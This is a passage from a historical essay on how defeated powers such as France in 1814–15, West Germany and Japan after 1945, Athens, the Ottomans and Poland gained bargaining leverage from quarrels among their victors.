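One common account gives Talleyrand most of the credit. In his foreword to *A Peace Congress of Intrigue (Vienna, 1815)*, a collection of participants' memoirs compiled by Freksa (1919), the translator Harry Hansen calls Talleyrand the most influential figure at the Congress. Hansen writes that Talleyrand noticed Austria's fear of Prussia and split the allies by dividing the two. *The Congress of Vienna*, part of a King's Collections online exhibition, says that Talleyrand proposed the secret treaty because he saw a chance to win France a seat among the great powers.

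Webster thinks that France was admitted to the main negotiations mainly because the four powers could not agree and had come to the verge of war. The dates support him. Austria and Prussia fell out in early November, after Frederick William gave in to Alexander, while Talleyrand was still excluded. Metternich formally approached Talleyrand only six weeks later.

The origin of the treaty is less clear. Castlereagh sent his draft to London, and Webster found that it agreed almost entirely with Talleyrand's French translation, which the three men signed. Friedrich von Gentz, one of Metternich's advisers, had sketched an alliance of Austria, Britain and France by late November. Talleyrand may well have suggested an alliance too, but others had thought of it without him.

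Both accounts are biased. Webster wrote his book in 1918 for the British Foreign Office and plainly admired Castlereagh, whose dispatches he relied on heavily. Talleyrand's reputation owes much to his own letters to Louis XVIII, in which he passes quickly over his setbacks. The strongest evidence that the deadlock gave Talleyrand influence is that his influence rose and fell with the allies' need for him. He was just as able in October as in December, but in October the four allies were still united in keeping him out.

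Talleyrand's skill may still have helped make France acceptable once the allies needed help. When he arrived, he told the Dutch envoy Hans von Gagern that France asked for nothing except a just division of strength among the powers, according to Les Amis de Talleyrand, an association of his admirers. He built his case on legitimacy, the principle that lawful rulers should keep or recover their thrones, which let him defend Saxony without appearing to want anything for France. Castlereagh could therefore ask for French support without having to refuse a demand for Belgium or the Rhine.

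The same policy also limited what Talleyrand could gain. Webster believes that he could have made "a great bargain" in December if he had been free to choose sides. But he had defended Saxony so firmly since September that he could hardly do anything except join Austria and Britain, so only one side was bidding for France. Webster does not say what the larger bargain would have contained, though the plan for a Saxon kingdom on the Rhine suggests one possibility. If France had not been committed to Saxony, it could have considered backing Prussia's claim in exchange for a weak neighbour, and Metternich would then have had to offer more.

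Talleyrand may not have been able to carry out such a threat. Alexander had tried to arrange a marriage between his sister and a French prince, but he and Louis XVIII did not get on. The French government wanted to work with Britain, and Webster thinks Talleyrand did too. Castlereagh also watched for any deal between Talleyrand and Alexander. When he suspected one, he pressed Louis through the Duke of Wellington and hinted that Britain might recognise Murat. So Talleyrand's promises about Saxony closed off an option that may never have been very good, and made it easier for Austria and Britain to trust him.

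### Napoleon's return and the second peace

Napoleon landed in France on 1 March 1815. The powers that had nearly fought one another in January issued a joint declaration against him on 13 March and renewed their wartime alliance on 25 March. Napoleon found a copy of the secret treaty in Paris and sent it to Alexander, presumably to divide the coalition again. Alexander already knew enough about the treaty not to be surprised, and with Napoleon back, the quarrel over Saxony was no longer worth pursuing anyway.

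After Napoleon's defeat at Waterloo in June, about 900,000 allied troops entered France and lived at its expense. Prussia and several smaller German states wanted to detach large parts of the country, including Alsace, Lorraine and French Flanders. Talleyrand was again negotiating for France, but Webster judges that he could not influence the decisions "in the slightest degree". The allies argued fiercely for two months, but this did not help him, because they disagreed about how severely to punish France and neither side needed French help to win.

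France escaped partition mainly because some of the victors thought partition would hurt them. Castlereagh had to persuade his own Cabinet, which wanted harsh terms. He argued that a strong France would help counterbalance Prussia and Russia, and that Britain would otherwise have to defend Europe against an infuriated nation. The first argument is broadly consistent with Kaplan's rule on readmitting defeated powers. Wellington warned that France would try to recover lost provinces at the first suitable opportunity. Alexander also opposed dismemberment, partly out of generosity. Webster is certain that Prussia would have got its way if the British ministers had taken its side.

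Fear of an understanding between France and Russia gave Britain another reason for moderation. The historian Paul Schroeder attributes the restraint of these years to a change in how statesmen thought about international politics. Slantchev argues instead that Castlereagh joined Metternich in protecting France only when a Franco-Russian entente became a real possibility. Webster gives this fear less weight, but confirms that Castlereagh appealed to it when he warned the Cabinet that Alexander might gain too much influence in Paris.

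In September 1815 Louis forced Talleyrand to resign and appointed the Duc de Richelieu, an émigré and close friend of Tsar Alexander. Richelieu accepted the allies' terms and then used the tsar's influence to soften them further. Russia and Britain now both had reasons to seek France's goodwill, since Russia wanted influence in Paris and Britain wanted to limit that influence. But France could get no more from them than a milder punishment.

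The second Peace of Paris, of 20 November 1815, was still harsher than the first. It reduced France to roughly its 1790 borders. France gave up small areas, including the fortresses of Saarlouis and Landau, to the Netherlands, Prussia and Piedmont. It also had to pay a 700 million franc indemnity and support an occupying army of 150,000 men for up to five years, at an estimated 150 million francs a year. On the same day the four allies renewed their alliance and promised to keep Napoleon and his family off the French throne.

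The burden eased over the next three years. Private creditors had claimed 1,200 million francs, but Richelieu settled the claims for 240 million in April 1818 with British and Russian support. The occupying army shrank by 30,000 men in 1817 and left after the Congress of Aix-la-Chapelle in October 1818. At that congress the four powers admitted France to the regular meetings through which they managed European affairs. They also renewed their alliance against France and told the French government so in confidence.

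### Whether a defeated power can be a partner

Robert Jervis gives a reason to think that France should not have found allies at all. After an ordinary war, the loser can soon be an ally, as in Kaplan's model. But after a war against a state that has tried to dominate the whole system, Jervis argues, the victors have unusually close bonds and regard the loser as "especially likely to disturb the status quo", so they do not consider it a suitable partner. If Jervis is right, a defeated would-be hegemon is less able than other losers to benefit from a quarrel among the victors, even though it needs one more.

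Slantchev answers that Vienna contradicts both parts of this claim. The victors were jealous and suspicious of one another, and by January 1815 they were close to war. Their quarrel brought France into the inner circle less than a year after Napoleon's abdication. He adds that even before the allies overthrew Napoleon, they had accepted that France would remain a great power. In his view, short-term alliances became rarer after 1815 for other reasons as well. Fewer small states were left to recruit, and each great power kept outsiders away from its sphere of influence.

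Slantchev is right that the suspicion Jervis describes did not prevent an alliance, but it affected how the allies treated France. Castlereagh told Wellington in November 1814 that he would lose influence elsewhere if people thought he was close to Talleyrand. He and Metternich tried other solutions first, and when they turned to France they wrote a guarantee against French expansion into the treaty. In 1818 the four powers still kept an alliance in reserve against France. A defeated hegemon could evidently become a partner, but it had to accept worse terms than an ordinary state would and wait until its conquerors had no better options.

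France's leverage also depended heavily on who governed it. The allies had fought Napoleon, but in January 1815 they were dealing with a king who owed his throne to their victory. When Napoleon returned in March, he ruled the same country and commanded much of the same army, but no great power would ally with him.

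## West Germany and Japan in the early Cold War

France rejoined the great powers' negotiations within a year of Napoleon's first abdication, with its own government and an army that Austria could use. Germany had no government after its surrender in May 1945, and the Japanese government took orders from an American general, Douglas MacArthur. The victors disbanded both countries' armed forces. By 1955, West Germany had joined NATO, the US-led military alliance, and Japan was an independent country under American protection.

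The governments of West Germany and Japan won large concessions from their occupiers, even though American, British and French troops held West Germany and American troops held Japan. This is puzzling because a defeated country normally needs two rival powers competing for its support before it can bargain hard, and an occupied country can't easily switch sides.

### From punishment to recovery

The victors first set out to disarm Germany and Japan, not to make them allies. The *Directive to Commander in Chief of United States Forces of Occupation* (1945) ordered General Eisenhower to treat Germany as a defeated enemy, disarm it and do nothing for its economy beyond preventing starvation, disease and unrest. MacArthur had orders to make sure that Japan never threatened other countries again. His staff drafted a new constitution, in force from 1947, that renounced war and armed forces.

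Punishing Germany soon became expensive because the western Allies were dismantling factories while feeding the people who could have worked in them. The economic historian Timothy Guinnane (2004) writes in *Financial Vergangenheitsbewältigung* that the Allies quickly saw this was absurd and stopped. In 1949 they combined their three zones into the Federal Republic, or West Germany, with its capital in Bonn and Konrad Adenauer as chancellor. Three Allied High Commissioners kept final authority over its foreign policy and disarmament.

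In Japan the change came in October 1948, when President Truman approved a policy paper, NSC 13/2, that drew on a report by the State Department planner George Kennan. According to Japan's National Diet Library, the paper's main recommendations were long-term American control of Okinawa, a larger naval base at Yokosuka, stronger police, a peace treaty without punitive terms, and the return of politicians and businessmen whom the occupiers had purged. Economic recovery became the chief aim after American security, according to *The Yoshida Doctrine as a Myth* (Sugita 2016). By 20 December, Washington had sent MacArthur two telegrams to put the paper into effect, according to the *Memorandum by the Director of the Office of Far Eastern Affairs* (Butterworth 1948). Joseph Dodge, a Detroit banker, arrived in February 1949 and imposed a balanced budget that brought inflation down almost at once.

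At this stage, Japan's victors had decided to treat it better for their own reasons, not because Japan had negotiated better terms. They still kept Okinawa.

NSC 13/2 left open whether Japan should have an army. As Sugita shows, American officials disagreed sharply. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted Japanese soldiers because they were short of their own, but MacArthur and Kennan opposed the idea. The Central Intelligence Agency warned that a rearmed Japan might come to terms with the communist world if its economy depended on it. So American officials already doubted Japan's loyalty before anyone in Tokyo tried to exploit that doubt.

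### Adenauer's offer of soldiers

North Korea invaded South Korea in June 1950. According to an official history by the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1998), the invasion mattered far beyond Korea because Moscow had sanctioned open aggression in a place where it had little at stake. A Soviet plan for world domination therefore began to look plausible, and the Truman administration sharply raised its estimate of what American security required. Like Korea, Germany was divided and had a communist half that was arming.

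In August, Adenauer told the High Commissioners that Stalin intended to do in West Germany what he had done in Korea. He then sent two memoranda to John McCloy, the American commissioner, in time for a meeting of the American, British and French foreign ministers in New York.

In his memorandum on security, *Memorandum des Bundeskanzlers Adenauer*, Adenauer (1950) counted 22 Soviet divisions in East Germany with 5,000 to 6,000 tanks. The East German "people's police" had moved 70,000 men into military units, and he expected it to reach 300,000. Two American divisions, two British divisions and some French units stood against these forces. The West German government had only a weak customs guard and wanted a federal police force. Adenauer asked for more Allied troops. He offered a German contingent if the West Europeans formed an international army, but ruled out a separate German national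 army.

In the other memorandum, Adenauer asked the Allies in return to end the state of war with Germany, to redefine the occupation as protection against outside attack, and to replace occupation rule step by step with treaties. He argued that Germans would make sacrifices for Europe only if the road to freedom was as open to them as to other West Europeans.

He described a population that was losing faith in Western protection and sinking into a dangerous lethargy, rather than threatening to turn to the Soviet Union. He wanted the Allies to worry that West Germans would be useless to them, which was much more believable than West Germany siding with Stalin.

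The offer was risky at home. The interior minister, Gustav Heinemann, asked to resign because Adenauer had sent the security memorandum without a cabinet decision. The French were pleased that Adenauer had rejected a national army but refused to allow a federal police force. On 19 September, the three foreign ministers agreed to simplify the occupation statute, which set out the Allies' powers, and to consider German participation in a European army, according to CVCE's *The need for German rearmament*, a collection of documents on European integration. Adenauer continued to link the two subjects. In his *Aide-memoire from Konrad Adenauer to the Allied High Commission (16 November 1950)*, he told the commissioners that the statute had to change if Germans were to be ready to help defend Europe.

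In 1951, before West Germany had raised any troops, Bonn received part of what it wanted in return for rearming. The Allies let it open a foreign ministry and ended the state of war, and Truman sent four more American divisions to Europe. But every step toward the West made early reunification with East Germany less likely. *German History in Documents and Images' Sowjetischer Grundriß eines Friedensvertrages (1952)* presents rearmament as Bonn's chance to shed limits on its sovereignty, and also notes the risk to reunification.

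### The Soviet counter-offer

On 10 March 1952 the Soviet government tried to stop West Germany from joining the Western defence system with a proposal usually called the Stalin Note (Soviet Foreign Ministry, *The Soviet Ministry for Foreign Affairs to the Embassy of the United States*, 1952). The table compares the proposal with the treaties that West Germany signed with the Western powers that May.

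| Question | Soviet proposal | Western treaties |
|---|---|---|
| German unity | One state, with an all-German government | A common goal, with no date |
| Armed forces | A national army, navy and air force | German units in a European army |
| Alliances | None against any of Germany's wartime enemies | Membership of the Western defence community |
| Foreign troops | All leave within a year of the peace treaty | Stay in West Germany |
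| Borders | Those of the 1945 Potsdam conference | Left to a later peace treaty |

The Soviets also offered free access to world markets, support for UN membership, and equal civil rights for former officers and for former Nazis who weren't serving sentences. On paper, this was a serious second bid. A reunited Germany could have had its own general staff, which no Western government was then willing to allow.

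The United States objected to that point in its reply of 25 March, treating German national forces as incompatible with a defensive European community (*Note from the American Embassy in Moscow to the Soviet Foreign Ministry*, 1952, in German History in Documents and Images). According to Deutschlandmuseum's *A missed chance for reunification?*, the Western governments regarded the Soviet proposal as a ruse to disrupt their defence plans, and both German states were by then closely tied to their blocs. Historians who have worked in the Soviet archives still disagree about whether Stalin meant the offer seriously.

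Adenauer did not want to find out, because a neutral Germany would have had to trust the Soviet Union to leave it alone after the Western troops had gone home. Like Talleyrand in December 1814, he had committed himself to one side, which made him easier to trust but meant he could not use a rival offer as leverage.

He probably could not have accepted the offer anyway. The Soviets sent their note to Washington, London and Paris, not to Bonn. The four victors still held the right to decide on a German peace treaty, so West Germany was more the subject of the bidding than a party to it. The Soviet bid may have sped up the Western treaties, since they followed within eleven weeks, but the talks had begun the year before, so it's hard to attribute any particular concession to the note.

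### Debt relief and NATO

Unpaid debts were an obstacle to full sovereignty for West Germany. The Nazis had stopped paying most of Germany's foreign loans from the 1920s, and the western Allies had lent more since 1945. Guinnane reports that McCloy warned the Germans in 1949 to expect no new private credit until they had dealt with the old debts, and that Allied officials made a settlement a condition for ending the occupation. Adenauer accepted responsibility for the debts in March 1951.

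The creditors signed the London debt agreement on 27 February 1953. It cut pre-war debts and unpaid interest from about 16 billion marks to 7.5 billion, and post-war debts from about 16 billion to 7 billion. The United States reduced its own claim from $3.2 billion to $1.5 billion, provided that the pre-war creditors also got a satisfactory settlement. Hansard (1953), the record of the British parliament, shows that Britain and France attached a similar condition to their smaller claims. For five years West Germany had to pay only interest, which in 1953 was 567 million marks, less than its trade surplus of 708 million. The agreement left out claims for damage in the Second World War.

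Hermann Abs, the banker who led the German delegation, based his case on Germany's weakness throughout. He told the creditors that Germany could send only so much money abroad, so paying one of them more would mean paying the others less. The creditors therefore competed with each other. Adenauer almost undermined Abs's case by promising a very large payment to Israel and to Jewish organisations, which the creditors took as a sign that Germany could afford more.

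Much of the relief was less exceptional than it looks. Guinnane calculates that after the American reduction, loans made up roughly 15 percent of West Germany's Marshall Plan aid, about the same share as for Britain and France. But *The economic consequences of the 1953 London Debt Agreement (2019)* finds that debt relief probably helped growth by leaving more money for public investment and social spending. The German parliament first voted the agreement down because some members resented its treatment of French aid, then approved it under what Guinnane calls "brutal American pressure".

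The plan for a European army ended when the French parliament rejected it in August 1954. Britain and the United States then arranged for West Germany to join NATO directly. The occupation ended on 5 May 1955, and West Germany took its seat four days later. It could now have a national army, which was more than Adenauer had asked for in 1950. In return it placed its forces under NATO command and promised not to make atomic, biological or chemical weapons on its territory. The three Allies kept their troops in West Germany and retained their rights over Berlin and a future German peace treaty.

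The first German volunteers joined the new army in November 1955, six months after Bonn had received its sovereignty. Riker's recruits had to help first and hope for a reward later, whereas West Germany got its reward first. The Allies could risk this because they already had armies in Germany, so a government that broke its word would have had to do so with Allied troops in the country.

### What Japan gave for independence

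In May 1950, before the Korean War began, Prime Minister Shigeru Yoshida sent his finance minister, Hayato Ikeda, to Washington with a secret message. Japan wanted a peace treaty as soon as possible, and if the Americans hesitated to ask to keep troops in Japan afterwards, Yoshida's government would find a way to offer to host them.

The offer was valuable because MacArthur believed that 95 percent of Japanese opposed American bases. He had told a colleague that the United States should drop the idea unless Japan wholeheartedly requested them. American troops could stay by force while the occupation lasted, but only a Japanese government could invite them, so consent was one of the few things a disarmed country could still bargain with.

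Yoshida then made his consent look harder to get. In July he told a parliamentary committee that he opposed leasing bases to any foreign country, but he privately told the head of the British mission that he would allow them. Sugita thinks that he wanted a stronger bargaining position with the Americans, though he also had to reassure Japan's neighbours and contain opposition at home. The bluff can't have helped him much after Ikeda's message. By September the American secretaries of state and defense had agreed to demand the right to keep as many forces in Japan as they thought necessary, wherever and for as long as they chose.

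John Foster Dulles, who negotiated the treaty for Truman, flew to Tokyo in January 1951. His deputy recorded that Dulles told Congress he wanted to learn how dependable a commitment Japan would make and what it would cost (Allison, 1951, *Memorandum by the Special Assistant to the Consultant (Allison)*). Japan had lost its normal trade with China and Manchuria, and if Southeast Asia also fell to communism, supplying Japan might cost the United States another $250 million a year.

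A few days later Dulles asked the officials who allocated American raw materials for help. He told them it would be futile to expect Japan to keep away from communism if the United States used all the materials itself (Allison, 1951, *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Deputy to the Consultant (Allison)*). Japan needed only about 5 million tons of iron ore and 2 million tons of coking coal. The officials thought they could probably supply this, but they would not promise quantities.

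In the talks, Dulles asked for at least a token military contribution, but Yoshida avoided specifics. His aide Jiro Shirasu had already suggested that the Americans use Japanese factories instead of Japanese soldiers. On 1 February the Japanese agreed in writing to host American forces, and two days later they proposed new security forces of 50,000 men, separate from the police.

Yoshida gave way on Okinawa with little resistance. At a staff meeting on 1 February, Dulles said he had warned Yoshida not to let a public campaign start over the Ryukyus, the island chain that includes Okinawa. Yoshida had seemed to accept this, according to the minutes (*Memorandum by Mr. Robert A. Fearey*). The peace treaty let the United States govern the islands indefinitely and left Japan only a residual claim to sovereignty. The Americans returned the northernmost islands in 1953 and kept Okinawa until 1972.

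Forty-eight Allied countries signed the peace treaty with Japan in San Francisco on 8 September 1951, but the Soviet Union refused. The terms on reparations were mild. The treaty recognised that Japan ought to pay for the damage it had done but could not pay in full and keep its economy viable. Japan had to negotiate with the countries it had occupied, mainly about supplying the labour and skills of its people. The Allies could keep Japanese property in their own territories, but they waived their other reparations claims. In 1954, according to a U.S. State Department record, Dulles told Yoshida that reparations were an investment in goodwill and trade. Yoshida still pleaded poverty and suggested that the United States might guarantee the payments in case they became too heavy.

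Japan paid for the generous peace with an unequal security treaty. Acheson, the American secretary of state, wanted its terms kept out of the peace conference, and a record at the Truman Library shows that Yoshida agreed to secrecy. The two governments signed it that same evening in a club for noncommissioned officers. The historian Shingo Nakajima, in *Formation of Japan-U.S. Security Arrangements*, sets out why many Japanese resented it:

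- Japan had to provide bases, but the United States did not have to defend Japan.
- American troops could put down internal disturbances if the Japanese government asked.
- The Americans did not have to consult Japan about major troop movements.
- The treaty had no expiry date.

More than 200,000 American troops were in Japan after it regained its independence in April 1952. Yoshida had also promised Dulles in a letter that Japan would make peace with the Chinese Nationalists on Taiwan, not with the communist government in Beijing. Dulles had to explain the promise to British ministers in January 1952, according to a U.S. State Department record of the talks. It weakened Japan's outside option, because China was the obvious alternative to depending on American trade.

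### Yoshida's resistance to a large army

Yoshida was more stubborn about soldiers than about bases. In July 1950, about two weeks after the Korean War began, MacArthur ordered Japan to create a police reserve of 75,000 men. His successor, General Matthew Ridgway, urged Yoshida in 1951 to double it within a year. Yoshida would publicly commit to only 110,000, according to a U.S. State Department report.

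*Memorandum of Conversation, by John Foster Dulles* (Dulles, 1952) records that in December 1952 Shirasu told Dulles the occupation had taught the Japanese that having armed forces was wrong, so the government would need to re-educate them before it could build a large army. Shirasu added that this principle was in the constitution, an awkward argument to answer because Americans had drafted it. Three months later Japan had about 100,000 soldiers in uniform, and Allison complained in *Memorandum by the Assistant Secretary of State for Far Eastern Affairs* (1953) that progress fell short of American expectations. By October 1954 the American embassy in Tokyo was warning that a serious push for more defence spending could greatly strain relations while neutralism was growing, as Drumright told Dulles in *Memorandum by the Deputy Assistant Secretary of State for Far Eastern Affairs* (1954).

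Many historians credit Yoshida with a far-sighted strategy of sheltering behind the United States, spending little on arms and investing in the economy, but Sugita argues that a weak, defeated country could not have kept to it if the United States had truly opposed it. American officials wanted bases far more than they wanted Japanese soldiers, and some still feared a Japanese army. The secretary of defense's list of essential requirements in December 1949 included bases but not rearmament.

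This explains why the Americans never forced the issue. But their complaints from 1951 to 1954 make clear that they wanted a bigger Japanese army than they got, so Yoshida still seems to have won on a matter that was important to them but not vital.

Yoshida also had his own reasons for rearming slowly. Nakajima stresses that rapid rearmament would have brought back officers of the old imperial army, whom Yoshida distrusted. The finance ministry and the central bank did not want to spend scarce capital on weapons, while the main business federation was planning for thirty divisions. Yoshida's conservative rival Ichiro Hatoyama wanted to revise the constitution, introduce conscription and depend less on the United States. Japan's light armament was therefore partly a Japanese choice, made under pressure from domestic opponents as well as the United States.

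### Whether they were swing partners

American officials thought a great deal depended on both countries. In January 1951 Dulles warned that the Soviets would become much stronger if they obtained German and Japanese industry. But he added that the United States would then have to spend and produce more to offset the difference. If it could, neither country's choice would have decided the Cold War, so on Dulles's reasoning they were very valuable partners but not swing partners in the strict sense.

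West Germany and Japan also could not credibly have joined the Soviet side. Their leaders, Adenauer and Yoshida, were anti-communists. Western troops were stationed in both countries, and Soviet troops would have had to fight their way in. A West German government that tried to change sides would have faced the armies it relied on for protection, and Japan depended on American cotton, ore and coal.

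Neutrality was much easier to imagine, especially for Japan. In February 1951, Dean Rusk of the State Department feared that the communists would bid for Japan's support if the United States had to enforce limits on Japanese rearmament (U.S. State Department, *Editorial Note*). The American embassy in Tokyo wrote in 1954 that Japan had "no basic convictions" for or against either side and would go with the winner. In January 1955, Washington learned that Soviet representatives had visited Hatoyama, by then prime minister, at his home (U.S. State Department, *Memorandum of a Conversation, Department of State, Washington, January 28, 1955*, 1955). Hatoyama restored diplomatic relations with Moscow the following year, but Japan stayed in its alliance with the United States.

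Even a government that never threatened to become neutral could benefit from this fear. Suppose that American officials valued a friendly Japan at 100, and that they put the risk of losing it at 30 percent if its economy stayed weak and 10 percent if it recovered. Recovery would then have been worth up to 20 to them, because it would have cut the risk by 20 percentage points. They would have paid for it even if they trusted Yoshida completely, because poverty might lead voters to replace him. Sugita accordingly calls weakness Japan's best asset in dealing with the United States.

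The same reasoning helps to explain which requests succeeded. The Americans had their own reasons to grant raw materials, mild reparations and debt relief, because these made a friendly country more stable. They did not insist on a large Japanese army, which might have made Japan less stable. But returning Okinawa would have meant losing an important base, and refusing carried little immediate risk once Yoshida had agreed to keep the subject quiet. By discouraging a public campaign, he may have given up his only way to make refusal riskier.

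Leverage from weakness works badly if the patron suspects that the weakness is deliberate. In the 1920s, as Guinnane notes, Germany's creditors argued about whether Germany was deliberately making itself unable to pay. The London negotiators therefore let West Germany postpone some old interest until reunification, an event largely beyond Bonn's control, and payments began in 1990. Yoshida faced a similar suspicion whenever he cited public opinion to justify slow rearmament. It helped him that American diplomats in Tokyo had themselves found widespread opposition to rearmament.

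### East Germany's weaker position

East Germany had much less to bargain with after the same defeat. The Soviets had taken so much in reparations that they seriously damaged its ability to rebuild. East Germany's leaders also supplied armed men earlier than Adenauer did. By Adenauer's count, the people's police already had tens of thousands of men in military units in 1950, when he was still asking for permission to form a federal police force. There is no sign that East Germany could demand a change in its relations with Moscow in return for those men, as Adenauer demanded a new occupation statute in return for a West German contingent.

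The Stalin Note episode shows how dependent the East German government was on Moscow. In February 1952 it asked all four occupying powers for a quick peace treaty, and only the Soviet Union replied. The Soviets then proposed a united Germany in which the East German state would have disappeared, and presented this as support for the East German request. No Western government was courting East Germany, so its leaders had nobody else to turn to if Moscow traded them away.

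East Germany's weakness did eventually win it a concession. After workers rose against the government in June 1953 and Soviet tanks put them down, Moscow agreed to end reparations from January 1954. A collapse in East Germany would have hurt the Soviet Union too, but Moscow could keep its clients in power by force, and they did not face free elections. So East Germany's rulers could not argue, as Adenauer and Yoshida could, that excessive demands might lose them their voters. They could point only to a revolt that Soviet troops had already crushed.

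### What survived, and what recovery cost

American officials mentioned industry more often than any other asset, and it had value even before either country had soldiers to offer. On the day of Adenauer's memoranda, Walter Hallstein negotiated for Bonn in Paris over the plan to pool Western Europe's coal and steel, according to a record printed in the same volume as the memoranda. Jean Monnet, who chaired the talks, expected German mines to sell an extra 10 million tons of coal in France while French output fell by the same amount. Hallstein still refused any arrangement that would raise German prices and rejected a proposed levy of around 5 percent. Although West Germany had no army, its coal and steel let it negotiate much as an ordinary state would.

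Skilled people had survived as well, including some whom the victors had reason to distrust. Abs had been a manager of Deutsche Bank under the Nazis and held supervisory posts in firms that operated in occupied eastern Europe. A Yugoslav court convicted him of war crimes in his absence. In Japan, MacArthur's intelligence chief protected a group of former staff officers who drew up plans for a new army. Some Americans had quickly come to value the expertise of men they had recently fought, though Yoshida kept the group's leader from commanding the police reserve.

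West Germany and Japan had strategic locations that the victors could not take away. West Germany lay where a Soviet attack on Western Europe would probably begin, and Japan was part of the island chain from which the United States meant to defend the Pacific. But a country's location can be useful to an ally without giving the country much power. The Americans could use Okinawa while its people had almost no say, and bases on the main islands required only a cooperative government.

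Recovery also made both countries depend on the United States, which had helped them. American military orders brought Japan about $500 million a year until 1961 and paid for its large trade deficits. Japan's finance officials used this support to build up civilian industry, but because of the deficits, a break with Washington would have been painful throughout the 1950s. West Germany could support itself economically sooner, with a trade surplus that reached 18.4 billion marks in 1968, but it still relied on American troops for defence.

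As their economies grew, West Germany and Japan could gradually ask for more. Japan's recovery made its plea of weakness less convincing, but it also made Japan a more useful ally, whose loss would hurt the United States more. In 1960 Japan obtained a new security treaty that committed the United States to defend it and allowed either side to leave after ten years. Okinawa remained under American rule until 1972.

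## Athens, the Ottomans, Poland and Native American nations

France, West Germany and Japan all regained influence within about ten years of defeat, but recovery is less common than these cases can suggest. The four cases in this section varied more: Athens recovered its independence, the Ottoman Empire took back one important city, and Poland waited more than a century to become independent again. The Native nations of eastern North America lost most of their land, even though rival empires had sought them as allies for generations.

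### Athens and its former enemies

Athens surrendered to Sparta and its allies in 404 BC, at the end of the Peloponnesian War. It had lost its fleet and could no longer import food. Sparta invited its allies to a congress on the terms of peace, and Livius' *Xenophon on the surrender of Athens* estimates that this took at least two months, during which Athenians starved. The Corinthians and Thebans wanted the city destroyed. The Spartans replied that they would not enslave a city that had done so much for Greece when Greece was in the greatest danger. Many modern historians suspect that Sparta also wanted to keep Athenian territory away from neighboring Thebes, which was growing stronger.

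Athens had to pull down its walls, give up almost all its remaining ships and follow Sparta in war. Sparta also installed a narrow oligarchy there. The Thebans had just asked for Athens to be destroyed, but they took in democrats who fled the oligarchy, and in 403 they refused to join a Spartan march against the exiles at Piraeus, the port of Athens. The victors were drifting apart within about a year, but none of them yet needed Athenian soldiers.

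Thebes asked for them in 395, when Sparta was about to invade Boeotia, the region that Thebes led. In the Athenian historian Xenophon's account, the Theban ambassador complained that the Corinthians, Arcadians and Achaeans had shared the hardships and costs of the war, but Sparta had given them none of the gains. He said that if Athens now led everyone Sparta had wronged, it would become greater than it had ever been, and that the Thebans were inviting Athens "to benefits far greater for your state than for our own".

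The Athenians voted unanimously to help. Thrasybulus, one of the former exiles, moved the decree. He pointed out that Athens was taking a bigger risk for Thebes than Thebes had ever taken for Athens, because Piraeus still had no walls. Only a year earlier, he and other Athenians had been anxious not to annoy Sparta.

Xenophon did not hear the speech himself, and some scholars think he invented most of it. Van Wijk (2021), in *Risky Business*, thinks his version probably preserves the gist. An inscription of the treaty is firmer evidence. Athens made the alliance with the Boeotians as a whole, not just with Thebes, and van Wijk infers that it accepted Boeotian control of places it had lost in the war, such as Oropos and Plataea. This is surprising, since the Boeotians were in serious danger and Athens could have demanded concessions. The Boeotians did demand concessions in 339, when Philip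 II of Macedon approached central Greece and Athens needed their help.

Van Wijk suggests that the Athenians asked for so little because they hoped to recover their whole empire once Sparta was beaten. If so, they settled for a promise that Thebes could make without giving anything up, because Thebes did not control the empire.

The alliance helped Thebes at once. Lysander, the Spartan commander who had defeated Athens, died attacking the Boeotian town of Haliartus. A second Spartan army then arrived under King Pausanias, and the Thebans lost heart until the Athenians came and lined up beside them. Pausanias asked for a truce and went home without a battle. But Xenophon gives several other reasons for his decision: Lysander's army had gone, the Corinthians had refused to come, the other allies had little enthusiasm, and the Spartans were short of cavalry. The decision was already close, and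 the Athenians' arrival probably settled it.

The Persian king had helped to pay for Sparta's victory over Athens, and he now changed sides too. In 394 a Persian fleet under the Athenian admiral Conon destroyed Sparta's navy, and Conon then used Persian money to help rebuild the Athenian walls. Athens never regained its full empire, but it was soon strong enough for others to want its help. By about 370 Thebes had beaten Sparta, and Spartan envoys came to Athens to ask for an alliance. Xenophon reports in *Hellenica* that their most effective argument was that Sparta had refused to destroy Athens when Thebes wanted to. The Athenians sent an army, so Sparta benefited 34 years later from the restraint that Kaplan's rule on sparing defeated powers would have recommended.

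### The Ottomans at Adrianople

Bulgaria, Greece, Serbia and Montenegro drove the Ottoman Empire out of most of its European territory in the First Balkan War, which began in October 1912. The peace treaty of 30 May 1913 left the Ottomans only a narrow strip of eastern Thrace near Constantinople. Bulgaria received Adrianople (now Edirne), a major fortress it had captured in March after a long siege.

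The victors quarrelled over Macedonia. Austria-Hungary had refused to let Serbia keep an Adriatic port, so Serbia tightened its hold on Macedonian land that Bulgaria had expected to get, as Richard Hall explains in 1914-1918-online's *Balkan Wars 1912-1913* (2014). Bulgarian troops attacked the Serbs and Greeks on the night of 29 June. While the Bulgarian army was fighting in the west, Romania invaded from the north and the Ottomans from the south-east. Ottoman troops entered Adrianople on 21 July, according to the Turkish Ministry of Culture and Tourism, less than two months after their government had ceded it by treaty.

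The Ottomans had no alliance with Serbia or Greece, but they did not need one because they had at least 200,000 soldiers close to the frontier. Some of these troops had stopped the Bulgarians outside Constantinople the previous November. The Ottomans met almost no resistance, though disease killed about 4,000 of their soldiers. The great powers protested because the peace treaty was only weeks old, but none would send troops to enforce it.

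Gains made without an ally are fragile, but the war had left Bulgaria too exhausted to retake Adrianople, and it gave up the city by treaty that September. Two years later, after the Ottomans ceded it a strip of land near the city, Bulgaria entered the First World War on their side.

The Ottomans recovered little of what they had lost. McMeekin notes that the reconquest moved the border about 200 kilometres west and gave the capital some protection, but the empire had still lost 80 percent of its European territory and about two thirds of its European subjects. The Ottomans could take land only from Bulgaria, the one victor in trouble. Serbia and Greece were winning and kept their conquests. They had no reason to offer the Ottomans anything, because Ottoman troops were already weakening Bulgaria without getting anything in return.

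### Poland and the three empires

Russia, Prussia and Austria each took part of Poland in 1772. Russia and Prussia took more in 1793, and in 1795 all three divided what remained. This gave them a lasting common interest in preventing the revival of a Polish state, since any of them that revived one would have risked a revolt in its own Polish provinces. When Poles rebelled against Russia in 1863, Prussia offered to cooperate with Russia. Prussia and Austria fought each other in 1866, but the war lasted only seven weeks and Russia stayed out of it.

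Before 1914, the main offer to the Poles came from outside the powers that had partitioned Poland. Napoleon beat Prussia in 1806 and set up the Duchy of Warsaw the next year, and tens of thousands of Poles fought for him. When he fell, most of the duchy went to Russia. An outside patron could evidently revive part of Poland, but only while he stayed in power.

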